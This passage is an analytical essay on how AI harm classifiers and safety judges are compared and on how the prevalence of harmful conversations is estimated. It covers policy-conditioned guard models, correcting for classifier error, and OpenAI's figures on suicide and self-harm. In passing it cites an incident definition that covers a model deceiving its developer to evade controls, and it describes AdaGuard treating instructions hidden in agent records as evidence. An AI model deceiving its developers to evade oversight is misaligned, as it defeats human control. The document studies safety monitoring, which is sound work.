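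Classifiers can also use the same category names but apply them differently, as the earlier mappings to MLCommons' categories showed. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts to train their own classifiers, which therefore learned its interpretation of the hazards, including its mistakes. They chose Llama Guard because its labels came closest to those in a separately labelled test set, with an F1 score of 0.52 averaged over the categories. That score reflects model errors, errors in the test labels and differences in interpretation, but it is too low to treat a Llama Guard label as equivalent to the standard.

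A common list still makes results easier to compare than unrelated taxonomies do. If a team using the list records that its physical-harm category consists of violent crimes and weapons, another researcher can add up the same two hazards and compare the totals. da Cruz Filho and colleagues could not compare their models directly with guards such as ShieldGemma and WildGuard because the taxonomies differ too much.

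### Europe's common form for moderation reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content, at least once a year for most and twice a year for very large platforms and search engines. The first reports had no common format, which made services difficult to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made common templates compulsory from 1 July 2025. Under the regulation, the first reports using the templates cover July to December 2025 for the largest services and all of 2026 for the others.

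The reports cover official orders, removed content and closed accounts, among other things. According to the European Commission's guide to the law, they must also include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Public health agencies seldom have to publish an error rate with a case count, although readers need one to interpret the count.

Error rates are comparable only if everyone calculates them the same way, from the same kind of evidence. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts, users appeal against 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 20,000. Its error rate is 2% of removals or 40% of appeals. Reviewers who checked a random sample of the removals might find that 6% were wrong, which is higher than 2% because many users never appeal. None of these figures includes harmful posts that the software left up.

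Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can mislead even more. If 1% of posts are harmful, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is only 90% accurate, although it finds 90% of the harmful posts. To show how well the software works, reports would need to give its sensitivity and precision, measured on a random sample of posts. Even then, a platform that measures errors against its own rules could have a low error rate because its rules are easy to apply.

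The largest services' first harmonised reports were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of the new data's quality and covers the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Its title suggests that the common form has not yet produced orderly data.

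Reversed decisions are another sign of moderation errors. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. A high number may reflect good procedure as well as poor moderation, because a platform with an easy appeals process will reverse more decisions than one that discourages complaints.

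### When harm has to happen

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a common definition of an AI incident. It covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares this definition with others. The EU's AI Act uses similar wording but sets a higher bar for "serious" incidents. California's definition also includes some events that have harmed nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition.

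The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also counts near misses. It lists self-driving Uber cars running red lights as an incident, but the OECD's scheme would class an event that harmed nobody as a "hazard". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the catalogue's editors plan to align their own category of potential harms with the OECD's hazards. The paper also describes a difficulty in counting incidents that no definition of harm would resolve. A Dutch system that helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud could be one incident or thousands, depending on whether the editors count the system or its victims.

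### Comparability and local fit

A common definition helps most where local practices differ for reasons unrelated to what is being counted. Massachusetts and New Hampshire differed largely in how their health departments followed up positive tests, so they lost little of value by adopting one rule. The same would be true of two AI companies whose flag rates differ only because one of them counts borderline answers as harmful.

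The case for one definition is weaker where the differences reflect local needs. Even the Lyme definition keeps separate rules for two groups of states. Where the disease is rare, officials need to know whether a patient caught it locally, and CDC says the two approaches follow from "differing objectives". But nobody can directly compare case counts from Virginia, which uses the laboratory rule, with those from North Carolina, which does not. Harm taxonomies have similar local features, such as RabakBench's treatment of slurs about sexuality.

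Sidhu and colleagues argue that competing definitions of an incident cause friction because they determine legal duties, whereas several taxonomies can usefully coexist because they answer different questions. For harm classifiers, this suggests agreeing first on which messages count as harmful in a public report and giving developers more freedom in how they categorize those messages. But a shared definition of harmful alone would hide differences like those between the guard models that flagged similar numbers of messages but on quite different subjects.

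Operators could share a core set of rules, add their own local rules, and publish the counts from each separately. Suppose one operator flags 3,000 messages under the core rules and 900 more under its own, while another flags 2,800 and 2,100. Their totals differ by about a quarter, but their core counts differ by only 7%. Each operator would have to judge every message under the core rules first, or messages that meet both sets of rules could end up in the local count.

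Recording the facts that each definition depends on is more flexible. Germany's health departments record the clinical, laboratory and epidemiological evidence for a case separately. Krause and colleagues explain that computers can then convert the German categories to the EU's definitions, and that the data also fit WHO's reports. For a harmful answer, labellers could note the subject, the amount of usable detail, the target and whether the chatbot complied. An analyst could then apply several taxonomies to the same record, as long as those taxonomies depend only on the recorded facts.

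The Lyme states stopped collecting detailed records because it took too much work. AI companies handle far more messages than any health department handles test results, so people could record such details only for a random sample of messages. That sample would also show how counts under the shared definition relate to counts under a company's own definition, and how this changes over time.

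## Classifiers that take the harm definition as an input

Most guard models learn one definition of harm in training and apply it to everything they classify. A policy-conditioned classifier instead takes the definition, usually called a policy, as input along with each piece of content. An analyst can get figures under another definition by supplying a different policy and running the classifier again. That would make bridging studies easy to run, provided the verdicts follow the policy.

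### From a written policy to the broken rule

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models, takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a conclusion. The policy can cover anything a developer wants to detect. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that looks for posts about cheating. Developers train a conventional classifier on thousands of examples labelled under a policy. The classifier learns whatever separates the unsafe examples from the safe ones but never receives the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

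AdaGuard also names the rules that were broken. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built it to check AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It works in three steps:

1. Software puts the policy, a list of labelled rules, into the model's trusted instructions. The record of the user's request, the agent's actions and the results goes into a separate section as evidence, so that an instruction hidden in the record does not count as a rule.
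2. The model writes a short analysis.
3. It lists the label of every broken rule, or "NR" if there is none.

The labels have no meaning outside the supplied policy, so the classifier has to base its verdict on the wording of the rules. For example, an agent that tries to delete a file and fails breaks a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

An analyst can check the list of broken rules against human labels. The written reasoning is less dependable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

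A classifier trained on one definition can still be more accurate and use less computing than one that takes the definition as an input. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single policy with 14 categories of harm. On their own benchmark for that policy, it had an F1 score of 0.89 for users' requests. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which received the same policy as text, scored 0.77 and 0.75 and used about three times as much computing. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

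### One archive, several definitions

A classifier that takes the harm definition as an input is useful for comparison because it can judge the same archive under each definition in turn. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), using Gemini 3.5 to judge 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the model received. At that price, judging 10,000 posts under two policies would cost $130 to $245.

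Ovalle and colleagues did something close to a bridging study so they could test their classifier on public benchmarks that follow other policies. They had two general language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, judge every item under the Iris policy, then removed the 16% of items on which both models contradicted the original label. The table shows the effect of reversing those labels instead of removing the items.

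| | Items | Harmful, original labels | Harmful, after reversing labels | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,582 | 2,574 | 1,881 | 0.73 |
| Answers | 7,650 | 3,331 | 2,373 | 0.71 |

The Iris policy looks much narrower than the benchmarks' own policies, but the models' errors may account for part of the difference. On Ovalle and colleagues' benchmark, where the correct verdicts under the Iris policy are known, each of the two models missed about one in eight harmful requests. If both models missed the same requests, and the miss rate was the same on the public benchmarks, about 240 of the 792 requests they changed from harmful to safe would be mistakes. The ratio for requests would then be 0.82.

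A full comparison of several definitions also requires the right verdict under every definition for each item. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict under every policy matched the reference label. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. With five policies and unrelated errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

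### Policies seen and unseen in training

In the image study by Piao and colleagues, people labelled the same pictures under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. The researchers also fine-tuned a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on labels from a single policy and tested it on all five. No image is unsafe under L1, so the L1 column shows accuracy, while the other columns show F1.

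| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| On L1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On L4 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| On L5 | 41% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The model trained on L1 labeled everything safe under every policy, but this is an extreme case because L1 gives every image the same label. Training on L4 lowered scores by 12 points on L5 and six on L2, but raised them on L1 and L3. Training on L5 lowered scores by only seven points on L1 and one on L2, though Piao and colleagues describe these losses as severe. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of having the model imitate example answers, no score changed by more than about five points.

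F1 is a poor measure of whether a model follows a policy. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a program that flagged every image would have an F1 of 0.74. None of the 11 models in the study's main comparison scored higher. One of them, GLM-4V, scored 0.73 on L5 but 0% on L1, which permits every image, so it called all of them unsafe under that policy.

AdaGuard's results also depend on the policies used to test it. Feng and colleagues used two benchmarks in which a classifier must decide whether a record breaks any rule in a supplied policy. AdaptiveSafety, which they built alongside AdaGuard's training data, has 1,000 test records, mostly of agents at work, and policies of one to 100 rules. Some records are repeated with a policy that has a different permission, threshold or exception. DynaBench comes from the developers of DynaGuard, another policy-conditioned classifier, and has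 543 examples with a different set of user-defined rules. About half of the examples in each benchmark break a rule, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (4B) | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 59.0% | 51.6% |

GPT-5.2 did better on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, so DynaBench is not simply harder. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did best on their own developers' benchmark, which suggests that both rely partly on familiar kinds of rules and records. Qwen3Guard, whose taxonomy is fixed in training, also received the policies but found only 2% of the DynaBench violations, so adding a policy to an ordinary guard model's input does not make the model policy-conditioned.

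Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety also falls when a model has to name the broken rules. AdaGuard's 4B model listed exactly the right rules for 76.6% of the examples. The published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged 4% of the compliant examples in AdaptiveSafety and 29% of those in DynaBench.

### Changing one clause

A more direct test holds the content fixed and changes one clause of the policy:

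1. People judge each record under the original policy and under the edited one. This separates the records whose correct verdict changes from those whose correct verdict stays the same.
2. The classifier judges every record under both versions.
3. The analyst calculates two rates: how often the verdict changed correctly when it should have, and how often it stayed the same when it should have.
4. The classifier also judges the records again under the original policy, and under a rewording with the same meaning. These runs show how many verdicts change for no good reason.

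Both rates matter because most clauses affect few records. Suppose an edit should change 60 verdicts out of 1,000. A classifier changes 48 of those 60 and 47 of the other 940. It keeps 95% of the verdicts that should stay the same, but almost half of its changes are wrong.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports several results from such edits. In one case, a policy let an agent keep public analytics data for up to 90 days, and the agent asked for 90. After an edit cut the limit to 30 days, the classifier's safety verdict correctly changed to "unsafe", but its separate verdict on policy compliance remained "compliant". An analyst would have got opposite results depending on which output they used. In another case, the compliance verdict was correct, but the safety verdict was "unsafe" both before and after the edit.

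Larger studies have each run part of the test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took examples that broke a rule and deleted only the broken rules, so that the right verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B switched correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's 8B model switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should change nothing, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, but they compared it with a smaller general model, not with the model it was trained from. Deleting rules also tests only changes to "safe", and a classifier that always answered "safe" would do well after the deletion.

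*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by scoring pairs. Each pair shows the same image under a policy that permits it and one that blocks it, and a model gets credit only if both verdicts are right. Every prompt combines seven policies, one for each type of risk, so more than one clause may differ within a pair.

| Model | F1 | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
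| GuardReasoner-VL (3B) | 0.59 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 0.77 | 72.1% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of the pairs right. GuardReasoner-VL does far worse, most likely because it usually gives an image the same verdict regardless of the policy. Yet its F1 score is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. People were right about 89% of the time on single verdicts, which would give about 79% on pairs if their errors were independent.

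Most of PolicyShiftGuard's lead came from the first stage of its training, which used labels made under many combinations of policies. After that stage, it got about 70% of the pairs right. A second stage, on matched pairs, raised its score on pairs from 57.5% to 70.4% under policies held out of training, but lowered it from 83.1% to 73.8% under familiar ones. Its accuracy on single verdicts was still higher under policies of the kind used in the first stage (86%) than under the held-out ones (70%), where GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better.

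### Real changes and rewordings

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of change on safety judges that assess AI agents. They reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent, for example by moving its exceptions to the front. They also replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. The rewording column shows changes beyond those found in repeated runs under the original policy.

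| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a repeat | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about as strongly to rewording as to real changes. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, since a real change altered at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did for every judge. When the change was from strict to lenient, all but one of the 516 altered verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as expected.

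The last column shows a bigger problem for anyone comparing definitions. Between the same two policies, DeepSeek changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku. The two judges would therefore give very different estimates of how much wider the strict policy is, and we can't tell which estimate is closer just because the verdicts change in the right direction. The best judge also depends on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under the main policy and the most affected under another, so testing a judge on one policy does not establish how reliable it will be under the next.

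### When errors look like a difference in definition

Majumdar and colleagues show that classifiers can flag very different shares of posts under the same harm definition. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts using the network's harm categories, with a third settling disagreements, and they judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. Several models then classified the same posts with Bluesky's policy as part of their input. Llama Guard 4 flagged 7.5%, and the general model Llama 4 flagged 6.7%. Shieldstral, a classifier that Mistral designed to follow supplied policies, flagged 34.2%.

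Such errors are a bigger problem for comparisons because they vary with the policy. Majumdar and colleagues also collected 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, and found none of them unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 4.5% of these posts under Bluesky's policy and 15.3% under its own taxonomy. Most of this gap is probably error. Nobody labelled the posts under Llama Guard's taxonomy, but it is hard to believe that 15% of posts from such organisations violate it. An analyst with only the two rates would instead conclude that the taxonomy is more than three times as wide as Bluesky's policy.

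The length of a policy can have a similar effect. Models flagged roughly twice as many random posts when they had only short descriptions of the categories as when they also had detailed rules. A brief taxonomy could therefore look broader than a detailed one, even if people would apply both the same way.

The next table shows how easily classifier error can be mistaken for a difference in definition. In these invented figures, the classifier finds 90% of the harmful prompts under both definitions, and only its specificity varies.

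| Harmful under A | Harmful under B | Specificity under A | Specificity under B | Flag rates | Measured ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 99% | 99% | 9.9% and 11.7% | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 97% | 9.9% and 11.7% | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 12% | 99% | 97% | 9.9% and 13.4% | 1.36 | 1.20 |

The first two rows have the same flag rates, although B is wider than A in one row and equally wide in the other. A two-percentage-point difference in specificity is enough to cause this, and real differences can be much larger. For example, if 10% of the records broke each of two equally wide policies, and AdaGuard had the error rates from one of its two benchmarks under each policy, it would flag 12% of the records under one policy and 34% under the other.

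### What people still have to label

A classifier's verdicts can replace most of the human labelling in a bridging study once people have measured its errors under each definition, on material like the study's. The errors must be small compared with the difference the study is meant to measure, or the analyst must correct for them. To tell a specificity of 99% from one of 97%, people would have to label about 1,000 harmless prompts under each definition. With 200, chance could easily explain the difference. This work is worthwhile when the archive is large or when the analyst wants results for many subjects and languages, although the classifier's errors may also vary by subject and language.

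To keep a study small, researchers can use the classifier's verdicts to choose which prompts people label. Suppose the classifier judges 10,000 prompts under both definitions and its verdict changes on 800 of them. People could label those 800 under both definitions, along with a random 1,000 of the other 9,200, with each sampled prompt weighted by 9.2 in the results. The random sample is essential because a classifier that ignores a clause on which the definitions differ can give the same verdict under both, and the 800 changed verdicts would not reveal that mistake.

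People should do all the labelling when the expected difference is small, when the classifier fails the one-clause test on the clauses that differ, or when the labellers themselves disagree about what a clause means. Majumdar and colleagues asked two people which of two models had better applied Bluesky's policy in disputed cases, and the kappa for their agreement was only 0.27. A classifier would still label every one of those posts, but the analyst would have no agreed standard for measuring its errors.

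## Estimating how common harmful conversations are in use

Unlike the developer of a benchmark, the operator of a live service doesn't know how many conversations are harmful, but often needs that number for a public report or to see whether a new safeguard worked. The share of conversations that a classifier flags is a poor substitute because it includes false alarms and leaves out harm the classifier misses. Epidemiologists who screen a population with an imperfect test can correct for both errors if they know how often each occurs.

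### From flag rate to prevalence

The correction rearranges the earlier formula for the flag rate. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The estimated share of conversations that are harmful is a fraction. Its numerator is the classifier's flag rate minus its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Its denominator is the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful conversations it flags, minus the same false positive rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that act as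 judges.

In an earlier example, two classifiers flagged 13.5% and 7.9% of the same conversations because their error rates differed. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 for the first and (0.079 − 0.01) / 0.69 for the second. Both equal 10%, the true share of harmful conversations.

The correction matters most when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Its example has a true rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate (1 − specificity) of 0.1%. The first row of the table applies these rates to a million views, and the other rows change one error rate at a time.

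| Recall | False positive rate | Violating views found | False alarms | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% | 90% too high |
| 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 0.15% | 50% too high |
| 90% | 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 0.29% | 190% too high |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% | None |

A classifier that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless views still produces a measured rate nearly double the true one, because there are 999 harmless views for every violating one. In the last row, the total is correct only because 100 false alarms happen to offset 100 missed cases.

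The same classifier can overestimate the rate of a rare harm and underestimate the rate of a common one. With the error rates in the first row, a harm that made up 10% of views would be measured at 9.1%. False alarms also make a decline look smaller than it is. If the true rate fell by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only 24%.

### Sampling what people saw

Pinterest counts views because one item may reach millions of people and another nobody. Its daily estimate has four steps:

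1. List every item that somebody saw that day, with its number of views and a risk score from the platform's existing safety models.
2. Draw a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score.
3. Have a language model label each sampled item under the written policy in force that day.
4. Weight each item by its views divided by its chance of selection, and calculate the violating share of the weighted total.

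The fourth step corrects the bias that the second introduces, just as weights do in a bridging study that samples flagged and unflagged prompts at different rates. Using the risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the samples for three policy areas, so the same number of labels gave a narrower interval.

The risk score affects only which items the model labels. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. The interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Relying too heavily on the score is a bigger problem. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few low-risk items carried very large weights.

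Pinterest records the version of each policy and periodically relabels older samples so that its figures stay comparable when a policy changes. Outsiders still cannot compare its rates with another platform's because the company keeps the actual levels confidential.

### Error rates from the wrong sample

The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. Developers often measure these rates on whatever labelled examples they have, called a convenience sample. Such a sample may contain far more or far less borderline content than people see in actual use.

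Suppose 10% of harmless views are of borderline items, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.82% of those views and 0.02% of ordinary harmless views. The overall false positive rate is then 0.1%, as in the Pinterest example. The table shows the measured rate of 0.19% corrected with false positive rates from three different samples.

| Harmless items in the sample | False positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
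|---|---|---|
| Drawn from views, 10% borderline | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Ordinary items only | 0.02% | 0.19% |
| Half borderline | 0.42% | −0.26% |

The second sample removes almost none of the error, and the third gives an impossible answer. Pinterest avoids these problems by having people review a random part of the daily sample, so the measured error rates also reflect what users saw.

Even a proper sample has to be large to measure the false positive rate precisely. Among 10,000 harmless views, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about ten errors, but chance could easily make that five or 18. The corrected prevalence could then range from about 0.01% to 0.16%, even if the recall were known exactly. With 100,000 harmless views, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. Pinterest shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and applies the correction once the false positive rate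 reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

Chen and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with a newer method, prediction-powered inference, which does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If people have labelled a random sample of the same material,

prevalence = harmful share of the sample + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 adjusts the human estimate by the classifier's full correction for an unusual sample. A tuned version chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. The next table applies their formulas to two of the examples above, assuming a very large number of unlabelled items.

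| Method | Standard error: harm 10%, 1,000 labels | Standard error: harm 0.1%, 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.95 points | 0.0100 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.85 points | 0.0116 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.73 points | 0.0105 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.63 points | 0.0076 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. For the rare harm, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is even less certain than one from the human labels alone. Its remaining advantage is that it can use error rates from another study. This requires the error rates to be the same on the new material, and they often are not.

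### A gate that flagged nothing

If a classifier does not detect a problem, no correction to its results can recover how common the problem is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passed or failed each test conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, such as mishandled order confirmations.

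When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the correction is specificity − 1, so the estimate is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that flags nothing gives no basis for estimating the true rate. This is right for their gate, because its recall may have been zero. If human labels had shown that the gate caught 90% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 would have meant that at most about 4% were defective.

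The language model behind the evaluation wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. The developers had never connected the gate to the model's quality ratings. An analyst could have learned something from the notes after measuring how often they were right.

Even when a gate flags some conversations, low recall can make the corrected estimate very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a 10% flag rate could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, given a recall of about 20% and a specificity of 95% to 100%. This range is only an illustration, because they assumed the specificity and their recall figure applies to recurring patterns of defects rather than single conversations. The count of 23 defects is not a measure of prevalence either, since one conversation can contain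 several defects and one defect can appear in many conversations.

### One definition at a time

Sensitivity and specificity are measured against someone's labels, so the correction gives the prevalence under the definition those labellers used. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, taxonomy A covered 1,000 prompts, B covered 1,200, and both covered 700. Suppose a classifier follows A perfectly and so flags 10% of the prompts. It has no errors when measured against labels made under A, and the corrected rate is also 10%. If the labels were made under B instead, its sensitivity is 58.3%, its specificity is 96.6%, and the corrected rate is 12%.

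Both rates are correct, each under its own definition. If one company used definition A and another used definition B, their published rates could not be compared without a bridging study or a statistical adjustment between the definitions, even if both companies had removed every error from their figures.

Whether a flagged item counts as an error can depend on how the policy defines harm. According to Dobi and colleagues, false positives on Pinterest are usually borderline items close to what the policy forbids. A slightly wider policy would make many of them true positives without any change in the classifier.

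### OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm

There are few published figures on how often the harms that classifiers look for come up in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent".

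The two figures use different definitions as well as different units. The message figure also covers implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. Both figures measure signs of distress in users, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, so neither is a rate of harmful answers.

News reports blurred these distinctions. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied the 0.15% by ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users to get about 1.2 million people. It described them as talking about suicidal ideation, which is a wider category than planning or intent. heise online's *ChatGPT* reported the 0.15% as the share of conversations on the subject and the 0.05% as the share with concrete suicidal intentions. Neither figure is a share of conversations, and the 0.05% is based on the wider definition, not the narrower one.

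OpenAI compares the measurement problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A false positive rate of 0.05% would be enough to produce the whole message figure even if there were no real cases. OpenAI does not publish the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimates, so readers cannot correct them. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable as its taxonomies and methods change. Threshold changes could also shift the figures. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that a classifier used to block content sometimes underestimated severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. A similar adjustment to the classifier used for counting would raise the count even if users behaved the same way.

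Anthropic has not published a matching figure. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports how well the company's models respond, but not how often its suicide and self-harm classifier flags a conversation. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios on the subject, so its count would probably include more kinds of conversation than OpenAI's.

Estimates for other harms can be similar in size without being comparable. The Decoder reports an Anthropic estimate that about one conversation in 1,300, or 0.08%, has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic counted conversations by their possible effect on the user, while OpenAI counted users by their symptoms.

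### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania show the effect of counting users rather than messages more clearly than its figures for suicide, because the wording is the same for both counts. The rate is 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. The message rate is lower because most messages from an affected user are about something else.

The choice of unit can also change the direction of a trend. The next table describes an invented service with 100,000 users, each of whom has ten conversations of ten messages every week.

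| Unit | Affected in week 1 | Affected in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 (0.15%) | 50 (0.05%) |
| Conversations | 300 (0.03%) | 300 (0.03%) |
| Messages | 1,500 (0.015%) | 3,000 (0.03%) |

Depending on what is counted, the problem shrank by two-thirds, stayed the same or doubled from the first week to the second. Fewer people were in distress in the second week, but they wrote about it far more. An operator should count users to estimate how many people may need help, and conversations to judge how well the chatbot responds.

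False alarms accumulate when an analyst counts users instead of messages. If each user sends 50 messages a week and is counted after a single flag, about 0.15% of users would be wrongly counted even with a false positive rate of only 0.003% per message. Heavy users would be the most likely to be wrongly counted. A company therefore needs to measure its error rates in the same unit as the figure it publishes.

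The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period measured. If 0.15% of a stable group of users are affected each week, the share affected at some point in a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week.

Scores for a chatbot's answers also depend on whether the test scores single messages or whole conversations. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in 86% of longer test conversations. A long conversation gives the model more chances to respond badly, although the two tests also used different scenarios and criteria.

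### A lower bound made of two entries

Researchers outside the companies have to rely on public sources. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two principles from epidemiology, a standard case definition and a separate estimate of exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm. A raw count of reported incidents can rise because AI became more dangerous, because more people used it or because journalists paid more attention.

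They start with a precise question about who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. For self-harm, they consider conversations over a calendar year in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them.

They first looked for a lower bound in the AI Incident Database. A language model read the entries and gave each matching one a range for the number of harms. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure comes from 12 entries: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories that each describe a wider pattern. Two of the composite stories account for almost all of it:

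- **Chatbots.** AI Incident Database's *Incident 975* concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. It apparently supplies 10,000 of the total. The number refers to chatbots, not conversations, and only some of them concern self-harm.
- **Users.** AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* reports OpenAI's estimates that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. It apparently supplies the other 100,000 at the upper end. The number refers to users with any of several conditions, and does not show how the chatbot replied to them.

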